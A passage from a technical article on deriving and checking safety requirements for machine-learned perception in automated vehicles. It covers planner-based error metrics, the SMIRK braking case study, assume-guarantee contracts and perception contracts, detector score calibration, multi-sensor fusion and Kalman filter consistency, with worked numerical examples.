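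Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds, but these errors may still be harmful, since the thresholds are a choice and no car drove in response to the errors. The method also overstates the danger of some errors because it doesn't account for lanes. In about 90% of the critical misses of cars in nuScenes, the missed car was outside the vehicle's path, and half of those cars were more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying safety.

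The comparison of the three systems is more useful to someone writing a requirement. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and would have caused 1.5 times as much loss of speed. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most real cars. A team worried about needless braking would choose BEVFusion, while a team worried about collisions might not, and a single average would hide this trade-off.

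Another approach is to judge a detector's errors by how much they change the planner's output. In 2020, Philion and colleagues proposed a metric for this called *planning KL-divergence*. It compares the probabilities a learned planner assigns to possible paths when given the true scene with those it assigns when given the detector's output. The greater the difference, the worse the error.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a change in the plan is a weak sign of harm, and that the two are negatively correlated in many common situations. In their example, a car that sees a traffic cone in the wrong place may make a long detour and arrive safely, while another error may shift the path only slightly but make the car hit a real cone. The metric ranks the error that caused the detour as worse.

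They propose measuring how an error changes the planner's comparison of its options. In one of their examples, hitting a cone scores −10, stopping hard −5 and driving past the cone 0. The cone is actually at the roadside, so driving on is better by 5 points. The detector places it in the car's path, which makes stopping better by 5. The error has therefore shifted the comparison by 10 points and reversed the decision. An error that kept the cone at the roadside would not change the comparison, however far it misplaced the cone.

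This answers the objection about cones, but it needs a planner with explicit scores, and it repeats any errors in them, such as scores that understate how bad it is to hit a cyclist. Both metrics also give different results when the planner changes, so they are awkward targets for a supplier. They are better suited to finding the dangerous patterns, for which engineers can then set limits based on stopping distances and encounter rates.

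### A published derivation: SMIRK

Few companies publish their derivations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete derivation for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. The derivation follows AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448. SMIRK operates on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a detector uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second model, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't resemble the training data.

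Workshop participants identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, someone may die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, that can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. The system safety requirement addresses both hazards by requiring SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" led to a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, and the "only if" led to a requirement to reject objects unlike the training data. The team then set six measurable targets.

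| Target for the pedestrian recognition component | Origin |
|---|---|
| At least 93% of pedestrians identified within 80 m | An example in AMLAS |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | Inspired by the same study |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | Adapted from an earlier pedestrian detector |
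| Position correct to 50 cm | Adapted from the same detector |
| At least ten images a second | Faster processing would barely shorten braking |

The chain is logical down to the two requirements on the model, but the steps after that rely on judgement. The 93% in AMLAS only illustrated what a requirement might look like. None of the error limits comes from a tolerable rate of collisions, because the team rated the hazards for severity and controllability without estimating how often they would occur. The four-second threshold came from an earlier design too, but the team checked it against braking distances. It is generous, because at 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds and would need only 41 metres to stop, using the braking figures above.

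The 1% limit doesn't follow from the 7% allowance either. A detector that missed 7% of images would miss two or more in about 4% of five-image sequences, even if its misses were independent, and so would exceed the 1% limit.

Borg and colleagues tested the component on simulated people who did not appear in the training images, and concluded that it met every requirement. For the sequences, however, they used a limit of 3% instead of the 1% in the requirement. With the 1% limit, neither version of the component passes.

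| Within 80 m | Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector removed most false detections, but it also rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of one figure, a construction worker. No construction worker appeared in the training images, so the detector was working as intended when it rejected them. The overall miss rate within 50 metres was still 3.2%, below the 7% limit.

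These misses came in clusters. If they had been independent, about 0.4% of sequences within 80 metres would have contained two or more misses, instead of 2.3%. Of the six targets, only the one for sequences could reveal this clustering, and the model met it under the looser limit. In operation, SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistaken rejection can prevent it from braking for a person at all.

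The tests of the whole system didn't expose the problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the construction worker, and it passed 25 slightly varied repeats. But 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Two of the original scenarios still ended in a collision, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In one, the car was still travelling at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second when it hit a running pedestrian. Even then, SMIRK had met its safety requirement, which was to start braking when a collision was imminent.

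## Writing the requirement as an assume-guarantee contract

The hypothetical detector is allowed to miss three or more of five successive images in at most 0.01% of encounters. This limit suits a tracker that needs three detections in five. If someone later changes the tracker to require four, the limit becomes too loose, but the detector's specification would not show this.

An assume-guarantee contract states a requirement together with the conditions it depends on. If engineers write contracts in logic, software can check whether one component provides what the next one needs. It can sometimes also calculate what a missing component would have to provide.

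### Contracts as sets of behaviours

The usual definitions use sets. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) starts with a *behaviour*, which gives a value to every variable in the system, over time if necessary. For the car, one behaviour might be a ten-second approach to a pedestrian, with the true distance, the detector's estimate and the brake command at each instant. A *component* is the set of behaviours that can occur when it is present. A *property*, such as "the car never hits the pedestrian", is the set of behaviours that meet a criterion. A component *M* satisfies a property *P* if all its behaviours are in *P*, written *M* ⊆ *P*. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow, the intersection of their sets.

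A contract is a pair of properties *C* = (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the assumption and *G* the guarantee. A component *M* implements the contract if

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*,

so the guarantee holds whenever the surroundings meet the assumption. Outside *A*, the component may do anything. A detector whose contract assumes daylight cannot violate that contract at night, however many pedestrians it misses.

One contract *refines* another if a component that implements it can safely replace a component that implements the other. Formally, (*A*, *G*) refines (*A*′, *G*′) if

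*A*′ ⊆ *A* and *G* ∪ ¬*A* ⊆ *G*′ ∪ ¬*A*′,

where ¬*A* is the set of behaviours outside *A*. The replacement must work everywhere the original had to work, and guarantee at least as much there. Suppose the car's detector works up to 60 metres and locates pedestrians to within 2% of their distance. A detector with an error of 1.5% up to 80 metres refines it. A detector with an error of 1% up to 40 metres doesn't, because the tracker may rely on positions at 50 metres.

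The rule for combining components is short. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ to mean that any system containing *M* that satisfies *A* also satisfies *P*. Then

if ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩,

where ∥ means that the two components run together and "true" is an assumption that always holds. Let *M*₁ be the controller and the vehicle, and *M*₂ the camera and the network. If the controller keeps the vehicle safe whenever the estimates satisfy *A*, and the network's estimates always satisfy *A*, the whole system is safe. The rule splits one proof about the system into two, and only one of them involves the network.

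### How a mismatch appears

In this notation, a mismatch is a guarantee that doesn't imply the next component's assumption. Let *d* be the distance to the pedestrian and *e* the position error, both in metres. The hypothetical tracker assumes *e* ≤ 0.5 at any distance. The detector assumes *d* ≤ 60 and guarantees *e* ≤ 0.02*d*. Suppose for simplicity that it never exceeds this stated error. At 60 metres, the guarantee still allows an error of 1.2 metres, so it doesn't imply the tracker's assumption.

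The two components still work together where 0.02*d* ≤ 0.5, or up to 25 metres. Composing their contracts therefore gives a system that assumes *d* ≤ 25, a limit neither team wrote down. This limit is too small because, to stop in time for the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, the tracker needs three detections from five images taken between 29 and 23 metres, and only the last two are taken within 25 metres. The teams could reduce the detector's error to 1.7% of the distance or have the tracker allow for 0.6 metres of error.

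Pacti, the tool that Incer and colleagues built, performs this calculation when the contracts are lists of linear inequalities. The exact composition of (*A*, *G*) and (*A*′, *G*′) has the guarantee

(*G* ∪ ¬*A*) ∩ (*G*′ ∪ ¬*A*′)

and the assumption

(*A* ∩ *A*′) ∪ (*A* ∩ ¬*G*) ∪ (*A*′ ∩ ¬*G*′).

The last two terms of the assumption cover cases where a component fails to meet its own guarantee. Pacti omits these terms and eliminates internal variables such as *e*, so the new contract includes only the combined system's inputs and outputs. The Complex Engineering Systems Laboratory at the University of Michigan lists diagnosing incompatibilities between connected components as one of the tool's uses.

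In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) extended Pacti to contracts about sequences of events and tried it on an emergency-braking design with mostly illustrative numbers. A supervisor commands a speed based on the distance to an obstacle. When no warning is active, that speed may be as low as a tenth of the distance per second, or 1.8 m/s at 18 metres. The vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 m/s whenever the car is in its moving mode. Warnings stop beyond 15 metres, so between 15 and 20 metres the supervisor can send a command that the vehicle's contract excludes. Composing the contracts added an assumption that no obstacle is ever at those distances, which exposed the gap. A car approaching an obstacle would normally pass through that range, so a real design team would have to change one of the components.

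Pacti can also work backwards. The *quotient* of a system's contract and an existing component's contract is the least restrictive contract for the missing component. Incer and colleagues used it to derive a requirement for a detector that watches a pedestrian crossing. Their system contract covers distances *d* from 1 to 10 and requires the car to behave safely towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*). The controller achieves at least 1.58*T* − 0.622, where *T* is the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. Putting the two together gives

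*T* ≥ 1.02 − 0.063*d*,

with a minimum of 0.6 from the controller's own assumption. The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1, but only 60% beyond about 6.7.

Flaws in the contracts carry over to the requirement derived from them. At distance 5, this system contract accepts unsafe behaviour about half the time. The controller's figures also come from a model that samples each detection separately using the detector's average error rates. This treats successive misses as independent, but they seldom are.

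A formal check can also pass when two teams use the same word differently. If the detector's contract guarantees a "confidence" above 0.85 and the braking rule's contract assumes the same, the check passes even if one team means a raw score and the other a probability. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally that contracts are insufficient if the interface between components doesn't preserve the meanings the contracts depend on. Ariane 5's main computer had a problem of this kind when it interpreted diagnostic data as flight data.

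### Working back from the error states

A programmer chose the tracker's 0.5-metre limit, and the car might be safe with larger errors. An unnecessarily strict assumption makes developers improve a network in ways that don't make the system safer. The *weakest assumption* is the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate it without analysing the network.

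The example is an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

In their simplest model, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right of the taxiway, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centre line. It also points left, straight ahead or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. This gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The construction then has five steps:

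1. Check the controller with perfect estimates. If the aircraft left the taxiway even then, the controller would be at fault. In this case, it stayed on.
2. Remove the network and allow any estimate in any state. Some runs now end in an error state, because the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Work back from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error without a new estimate in between, count that state as an error too, since no estimate could prevent it.
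4. If the same sequence can end either safely or in an error, count it as an error.
5. Delete the errors. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, within the model, the aircraft is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy this assumption. They also extract *local specifications*, which are easier to test because they concern one image at a time. Satisfying all of them is enough to satisfy the assumption, but they may be stricter than safety requires.

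One local specification covers an aircraft that is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. The only safe command is to turn left, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the heading limit. Three of the nine estimates lead the controller to turn left, so the specification allows the network to report any of them: the true state, in the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight ahead.

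We can calculate how much this tolerance helps from the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for the real network on 11,108 images. If position and heading errors are independent, as their model assumes, the network gives the exact state of this aircraft only 31% of the time, but gives one of the three acceptable estimates 74% of the time. An ordinary accuracy score would count the 43% that are acceptable but not exact as failures, although the aircraft still turns left as it should.

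The remaining 26% are dangerous, so this network doesn't meet the specification. The probability that it violates the weakest assumption approaches 1 as the taxi gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version. The assumption depends on the controller as well as the safety limits, so engineers could also redesign the controller to tolerate more errors.

The assumption can refer to both true states and estimates, as in the local specification above, or to estimates alone. A program on the aircraft doesn't have access to the true state, so it can check only the second version. This version is stricter, because it excludes any sequence of estimates that could be dangerous. It is also far smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft it comes from.

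| Possible estimates | States in model of controller and aircraft | States in assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

The size of the assumption grows in proportion to the number of possible estimates, while the model grows much faster. But even the largest version of the model has only three headings and three commands, and divides only the position finely. In the simplest version, one turn moves the aircraft from the centre of the taxiway to one side. The proof applies to a real aircraft only if such a model captures everything the aircraft can do.

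### Learning a perception contract

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses continuous distances and angles instead of a few intervals. A *perception contract* states which errors in a perception model's estimates still leave the system safe. The paper defines "still safe" using an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If the invariant rules out accidents, a system that always preserves it will never have an accident.

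Their main example is a simulated electric car that follows a lane four metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, from which the software estimates the car's distance from the centre line, *y*, and its heading relative to the lane, *θ*. The invariant uses the quantity

*V* = √(*y*² + *θ*²),

with *y* in metres and *θ* in radians. *V* is zero when the car is centred and straight. With perfect perception, the controller never lets *V* increase.

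The perception contract is a set of pairs, each containing a true value and an estimate. A pair may belong only if a controller acting on the estimate preserves the invariant in every state that satisfies the invariant and has that true value. Whether an error is acceptable therefore depends on where the car is. A small error that might not matter in the middle of the lane could be dangerous near the edge.

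In its strict form, though, the invariant caused trouble in the middle too. When the car is slightly right of the centre line, even a very accurate network may place it slightly to the left. The controller then steers a little further right, and *V* increases. This breaks the invariant, although the car is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues therefore relaxed the condition to

*V*(next) ≤ max(*V*(now), 1),

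which lets *V* rise as long as it stays below 1. The relaxed invariant still keeps the car in its lane. The car starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre line and 15 degrees off course, so *V* begins at no more than about 1.23 and can never exceed that. The car therefore stays within 1.23 metres of the centre line, and the edge of the lane is two metres away.

To look for contracts, they generated 24,144 simulated images on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. For each image, they recorded the true position and heading along with the estimates. They divided these pairs into 40 regions by distance and heading, and used two programs to search for a contract in each region. They doubt that anyone could write the contracts by hand, because the network's errors vary so much from place to place.

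The first program, the *learner*, receives examples labelled safe or unsafe. It builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the true values and the estimates, that classifies every example correctly. The second program, the *checker*, looks for a pair of true values and estimates that the tree accepts but that could break the invariant. If it finds one, it sends the pair to the learner as a counterexample labelled unsafe, and the learner builds a new tree. The search succeeds when the checker finds no more counterexamples. The resulting contract accepts every safe training example in its region and, as far as the checker can establish, no unsafe pair.

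The solver sometimes returned false counterexamples because of rounding and approximated trigonometry. When it found only false ones, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, though they acknowledged that they had not strictly proved it safe.

The table below shows how often the search succeeded. A region is "safe" if every training image in it preserved the invariant. The decision tree used either two values, the errors in distance and heading, or four values, the true and estimated distance and heading.

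| Invariant | Speed (m/s) | Values used | Contracts found, safe regions | Contracts found, unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.8 | Two errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict | 2.8 | All four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | Two errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | All four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | Two errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | All four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

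Overall, the search found a contract in 209 of 240 attempts (87%). Relaxing the invariant made eight unsafe regions safe. In a second example, with a robot that drives between rows of crops, the search with all four values found a contract in all 25 regions.

One of the contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and already heading back towards it. Errors are dangerous when they make the car seem closer to the centre, or turned more sharply towards it, than it really is, because the controller then steers away from the centre. The main branch of the contract requires the position error in metres and the heading error in radians, both measured in this direction, to add up to less than 0.163. It also requires the heading error to be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Neither condition limits errors in the opposite direction, since these only make the car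 steer harder towards the centre, whereas a cap on the average error would treat both directions alike.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on 800 new simulated drives of 20 seconds each. They measured what they call precision, the share of pairs that a contract correctly classified as preserving or breaking the invariant. With the relaxed invariant, precision was 99.9% in safe regions. In unsafe regions, it was 80% for contracts based on the two errors and 89% for those based on all four values. With the strict invariant, precision was 90% to 92% in safe regions but fell to 54% in unsafe regions when the contracts used all four values.

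The result for safe regions is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the estimates there are harmless. In unsafe regions, the mistakes should mostly be rejections of harmless estimates, because a contract that has passed a complete check cannot accept a pair that breaks the invariant. A team using such a contract as a requirement would sometimes fail a network for errors that the car could tolerate.

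Contracts can also reveal dangerous estimates that a test drive would miss. In one simulated scene, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the controller held its course when it should have steered right. At low speed, the car still satisfied the invariant, and someone watching would have recorded a success. The estimate violated the contract because it would have led the car to break the invariant at higher speeds.

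### The part that nobody can prove

Both methods give the network's developers a requirement they can test without running the whole system. The developers run the network on an image for which the true position is known and check whether the contract allows the estimate. But a test covers only the images in it, and the composition rule applies only if the network satisfies the assumption on every image it could receive.

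Both groups concede that they cannot prove the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check infeasible because the network is so complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Astorga and colleagues similarly say that no formal specification exists of which images correspond to which true positions. A proof would have to cover, for example, every picture a camera could take from one metre left of the centre line, in any light and on any road surface.

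*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) splits the problem into *correctness*, which means that the system stays safe with any estimate the contract allows, and *conformance*, which means that the network produces only such estimates. Engineers can prove correctness, but they can check conformance only against data.

Their experiment suggests that much depends on conformance. They took 45 simulated driving scenarios in which a camera-based cruise controller had behaved unsafely. They used recorded data to learn which true states could produce each estimate, and had the controller respond to the most dangerous of those states. This made 33 of the scenarios safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time on average. They suggest that the other 12 remained unsafe because the network made errors that the learned sets didn't include.

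For some objects, researchers can calculate the image a camera should produce. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. The researchers use the shape and the camera's measurements to calculate the expected black-and-white image from any position. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a proven limit on its error that also covers images outside the training data.

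The proof itself assumes that the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set number of pixels, and that the object is fully visible and within a fixed range of positions. An engineer could reasonably check these conditions for a runway marking, but pedestrians have no fixed shape from which to calculate an image.

Even without a proof, a contract can help with a requirement that allows occasional failures. If the car is safe whenever *A* holds, the probability of an accident cannot exceed the probability that *A* fails. The hypothetical team can make "at most two misses in five images" the assumption and require that the detector violate it in at most 0.01% of encounters. The team would have to estimate the actual rate from test drives or by monitoring the car in use. Some researchers put probabilities into the contracts themselves. *CUBICS* (2026) does so for individual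 components but leaves combining them to future work.

Testing a contract is also harder than testing an ordinary property. A test counts only if the assumption held while it ran, so the testers need to know the light, the distance and anything else the assumption covers. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) lists as an open question whether there is a sound way to extend established testing methods from properties to contracts.

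## Checking scores that sensor fusion and tracking treat as probabilities

The hypothetical car's braking rule compares one score with one threshold, but fusion and tracking software multiplies scores from several sensors or successive images, so errors in the scores compound. A tracker can also use the detector's estimate of its position error to set how much weight each new position gets. Both uses assume that the detector's numbers match observed frequencies.

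For each box it proposes, the network calculates a number of any size, the *logit*. A fixed function converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and 2.2 becomes 0.9. In a common training method, the penalty for a real object is −ln(score), which is 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by enlarging the logits. This makes the scores more extreme without making the network right more often on new images.

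Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2017 by showing that modern neural networks were badly miscalibrated. Newer detectors differ in how well calibrated they are. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, was consistently overconfident. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes, tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and found that those in the YOLO family had the smallest calibration errors. A team therefore has to measure its own detector's calibration, and do so again after retraining.

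### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* groups reports by score and plots the share of correct reports in each group against the group's average score. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. The hypothetical detector's reports scored 0.99 are correct 98% of the time, so their point is close to the diagonal, but its reports scored 0.9 are correct 70% of the time, so their point is far below it.

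*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of reports in each group. For this detector, it is

0.8 × |0.98 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.048.

The detector would meet a requirement of "ECE below 5%", although the scores that trigger needless braking are wrong by 20 percentage points. A more useful requirement would limit this error for scores near each threshold the consumer uses.

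Even when the gap is zero, the scores can contain errors that cancel out. Suppose a different detector gives 200 reports a score of 0.9. Of the 100 reports of nearby objects, 98 are correct, and of the 100 reports of distant objects, 82 are correct. Overall, 90% are correct, so the diagram shows perfect calibration. But the braking rule should not brake hard for the distant objects, because fewer than 85% of them are real.

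Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, found such differences in calibration between small, medium and large boxes. They also proved that these lower a detector's expected average precision, because ranking reports by score no longer puts the reports most likely to be correct first. Küppers found only a minor connection between calibration and an object's position in the image, so a team should check which groupings matter for its detector. Distance, size and class are sensible to try first.

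The result of any calibration test can depend on which boxes count as correct and which boxes are included. Researchers often count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Scores calibrated to this standard will be too high for a planner that needs more accurate boxes. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) shows that DETR, a transformer-based detector, learns to give one well-calibrated prediction per object and push the scores of its other predictions towards zero. Including all of these predictions in the test gives a misleading result, so the test should cover the boxes that the consumer receives after any filtering.

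### Repairing the scores

Engineers can usually adjust scores without retraining the detector. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the common methods, all of which use a separate set of labelled images. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by about 2.6 brings the hypothetical detector's 0.9 down to 0.7, but it also turns 0.99 into 0.85, although 98% of the reports scored 0.99 are real. *Platt scaling* multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can correct both scores. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising series of steps, which can follow a more complicated curve but needs more data.

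Engineers can correct differences by size or position by fitting a separate adjustment for each group. Gilg and colleagues tried this with *histogram binning*, which replaces each score with the share of reports in its range that were correct. They used three box sizes and seven score ranges for each of 80 classes. Mean average precision fell from 40.1 to 35.7, because every report in a range received the same score and some ranges contained few examples or none. When they gave each range the same number of reports and interpolated between ranges, the precision rose to 40.4. The revised method improved most of the other detectors they tried by a few tenths of a point but made Faster R-CNN slightly worse.

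All these adjustments can fail when conditions change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors moved to new settings, notes that temperature scaling assumes the labelled images used to fit it come from the same distribution as the images the detector will process. After a change, a detector may be overconfident for one class or size and underconfident for another, and no single temperature can correct both. A position-dependent adjustment has more parameters that can become outdated, and some may be fitted to only a few examples. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that methods for settings without labels overestimate accuracy in the new setting when they are based on data from the original one, and proposes estimating accuracy from the new data instead.

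### Combining two detectors

Suppose the hypothetical car gets a thermal camera with its own pedestrian detector. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive a rule for combining the two scores from Bayes' theorem. Expressed in odds, the rule is

combined odds = (odds from detector 1 × odds from detector 2) / prior odds.

The prior odds describe how likely a pedestrian is before either detector reports. If they are even and both detectors give 0.9, the combined odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988, and the car would brake hard.

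This answer assumes that each score is calibrated and that the two detectors' outputs are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether a pedestrian is there, knowing one detector's output doesn't help us predict the other's. The detectors may often agree because they both detect the same pedestrian, but they must not tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the correct probability when both detectors give 0.9.

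| Share of each detector's 0.9 reports that are real | Errors independent | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.845 | 0.70 |

Recalibrating both detectors lowers the fused probability from 0.988 to 0.845, just below the braking threshold. But if the detectors always fail together, the second report adds no information and the correct probability is 0.70. Recalibrating each detector separately can't correct for that dependence.

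The combined probability also depends on the prior. If only one candidate in ten is a real pedestrian, a report from a detector whose reports are right 70% of the time is much stronger evidence than it would be with even prior odds, and two independent reports give a probability of 0.98. Chen and colleagues use even odds by default because this worked well in their tests.

They also leave a score unchanged when the other detector detects nothing. This makes sense if the thermal camera is switched off. But if it is working, detects 90% of pedestrians and gives false detections at 5% of empty places, the lack of a detection should lower a score of 0.85 from the ordinary camera to 0.37.

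Chen and colleagues report that their rule beat earlier methods by more than 13% in relative terms, and that it helped even when the detectors they combined were not independent. These results don't show that the combined scores are accurate probabilities. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so objects that both detectors find can be ranked correctly at the top even if they score 0.988 when they should score 0.845. That error can matter when a score threshold determines whether a vehicle brakes.

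Researchers disagree about how strongly the errors of real sensors are correlated. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that sensors can fail differently even in the same bad weather. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may detect an object that isn't there because particles reflect the light. If such errors were independent, far less driving would be needed to demonstrate safety. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that when several networks used the same sensor's data, their errors were too strongly correlated to allow this reduction. It did not test physically different sensors, but warns against assuming that their errors are independent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults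 that using different kinds of sensors does not prevent, such as software that delays or freezes the data before fusion. Misaligned sensors can also each appear to work correctly while the positions they report disagree.

Detector errors that are independent within each condition can also become dependent when conditions are mixed. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in fog, their errors are independent within each condition, and 10% of pedestrians appear in fog. Each detector misses 6.8% of pedestrians overall, so someone who assumes independence expects both to miss the same pedestrian 0.46% of the time. Both actually miss 2.5% of pedestrians, more than five times as many, and almost all of these double misses occur in fog.

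The most direct test checks the combined score itself. The team can collect 200 separate encounters in which both detectors gave about 0.9 and count the false ones. There should be two or three if the combined score of 0.988 is correct, about 31 if the true figure is 0.845, and 60 if it is 0.70. Successive images of one object don't count as separate encounters.

Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, vary the rule for combining detector scores according to conditions. They used clear-weather images to convert each score from one camera detector and one lidar detector into a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often that score occurs with and without a pedestrian. A small network then uses the part of the camera image around each candidate to adjust both ratios. They tested the method on 1,497 images and lidar scans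 from the KITTI driving dataset, each in clear weather and three densities of artificial fog.

| Average precision | Clear | Densest fog (30 m visibility) | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Lidar alone | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fixed fusion | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Context-dependent fusion | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The lidar detector was slightly better than the camera detector in clear weather but much worse in dense fog, so a rule with fixed ratios gives lidar too much weight in dense fog. But Venkatachalam and colleagues trained the adjustment on the same three fog densities and have not yet tested it in real fog. Again, average precision does not show whether the combined scores are calibrated. Their derivation also assumes that the context is equally likely with or without a pedestrian. They acknowledge that the context may include the object's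 appearance, in which case this assumption fails and the rule can count the same evidence twice.

### Position errors in a Kalman filter

Many trackers use a *Kalman filter* to estimate an object's position. The filter predicts the position, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the detector's measurement. That fraction is the *gain*,

*K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the variance of the prediction's error and *R* the variance of the measurement's error. The less accurate the measurement, the smaller the gain.

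Suppose both variances are really 1 square metre. The gain should be 0.5, and the new estimate would have an error variance of 0.5. But the detector is overconfident and reports *R* as 0.25. The filter then uses a gain of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and calculates its new variance as (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2. The real error variance is

(1 − 0.8)² × 1 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.68.

The estimate is worse than it could have been, and its actual variance is 3.4 times the stated variance. Any planner that uses the stated variance to decide how much room to leave will leave too little.

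Engineers can detect this without knowing the true position. The *innovation* is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. *Normalised innovation squared* (NIS) is the innovation squared, divided by its predicted variance, *P* + *R*. If *P* and *R* are both correct, NIS averages 1 for a single coordinate. In the example, the predicted variance is 1.25 but the actual variance is 2, so NIS averages 2/1.25 = 1.6.

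An average of 1.6 shows that something is wrong but not which variance to change. The average would also be 1.6 if the measurement variance really were 0.25 and the prediction variance were 1.75. Comparing recorded detections with surveyed positions can identify which one to change. Near and distant objects should also have separate averages, since a variance that is too small for one group and too large for the other can still give an overall average of 1.

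Trackers often use NIS to decide whether a detection belongs to an existing track, and reject detections above a limit. For one coordinate, a limit of 3.84 should reject 5% of correct matches, but the overconfident filter rejects 12%. If the team then averages NIS over only the accepted matches, the result is about 0.92, which seems fine because it is close to 1, the expected average without a limit. A correctly calibrated filter would average 0.76 with the same limit, so the team must either include the rejected matches or compare the result with 0.76.

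### Experiments with trackers

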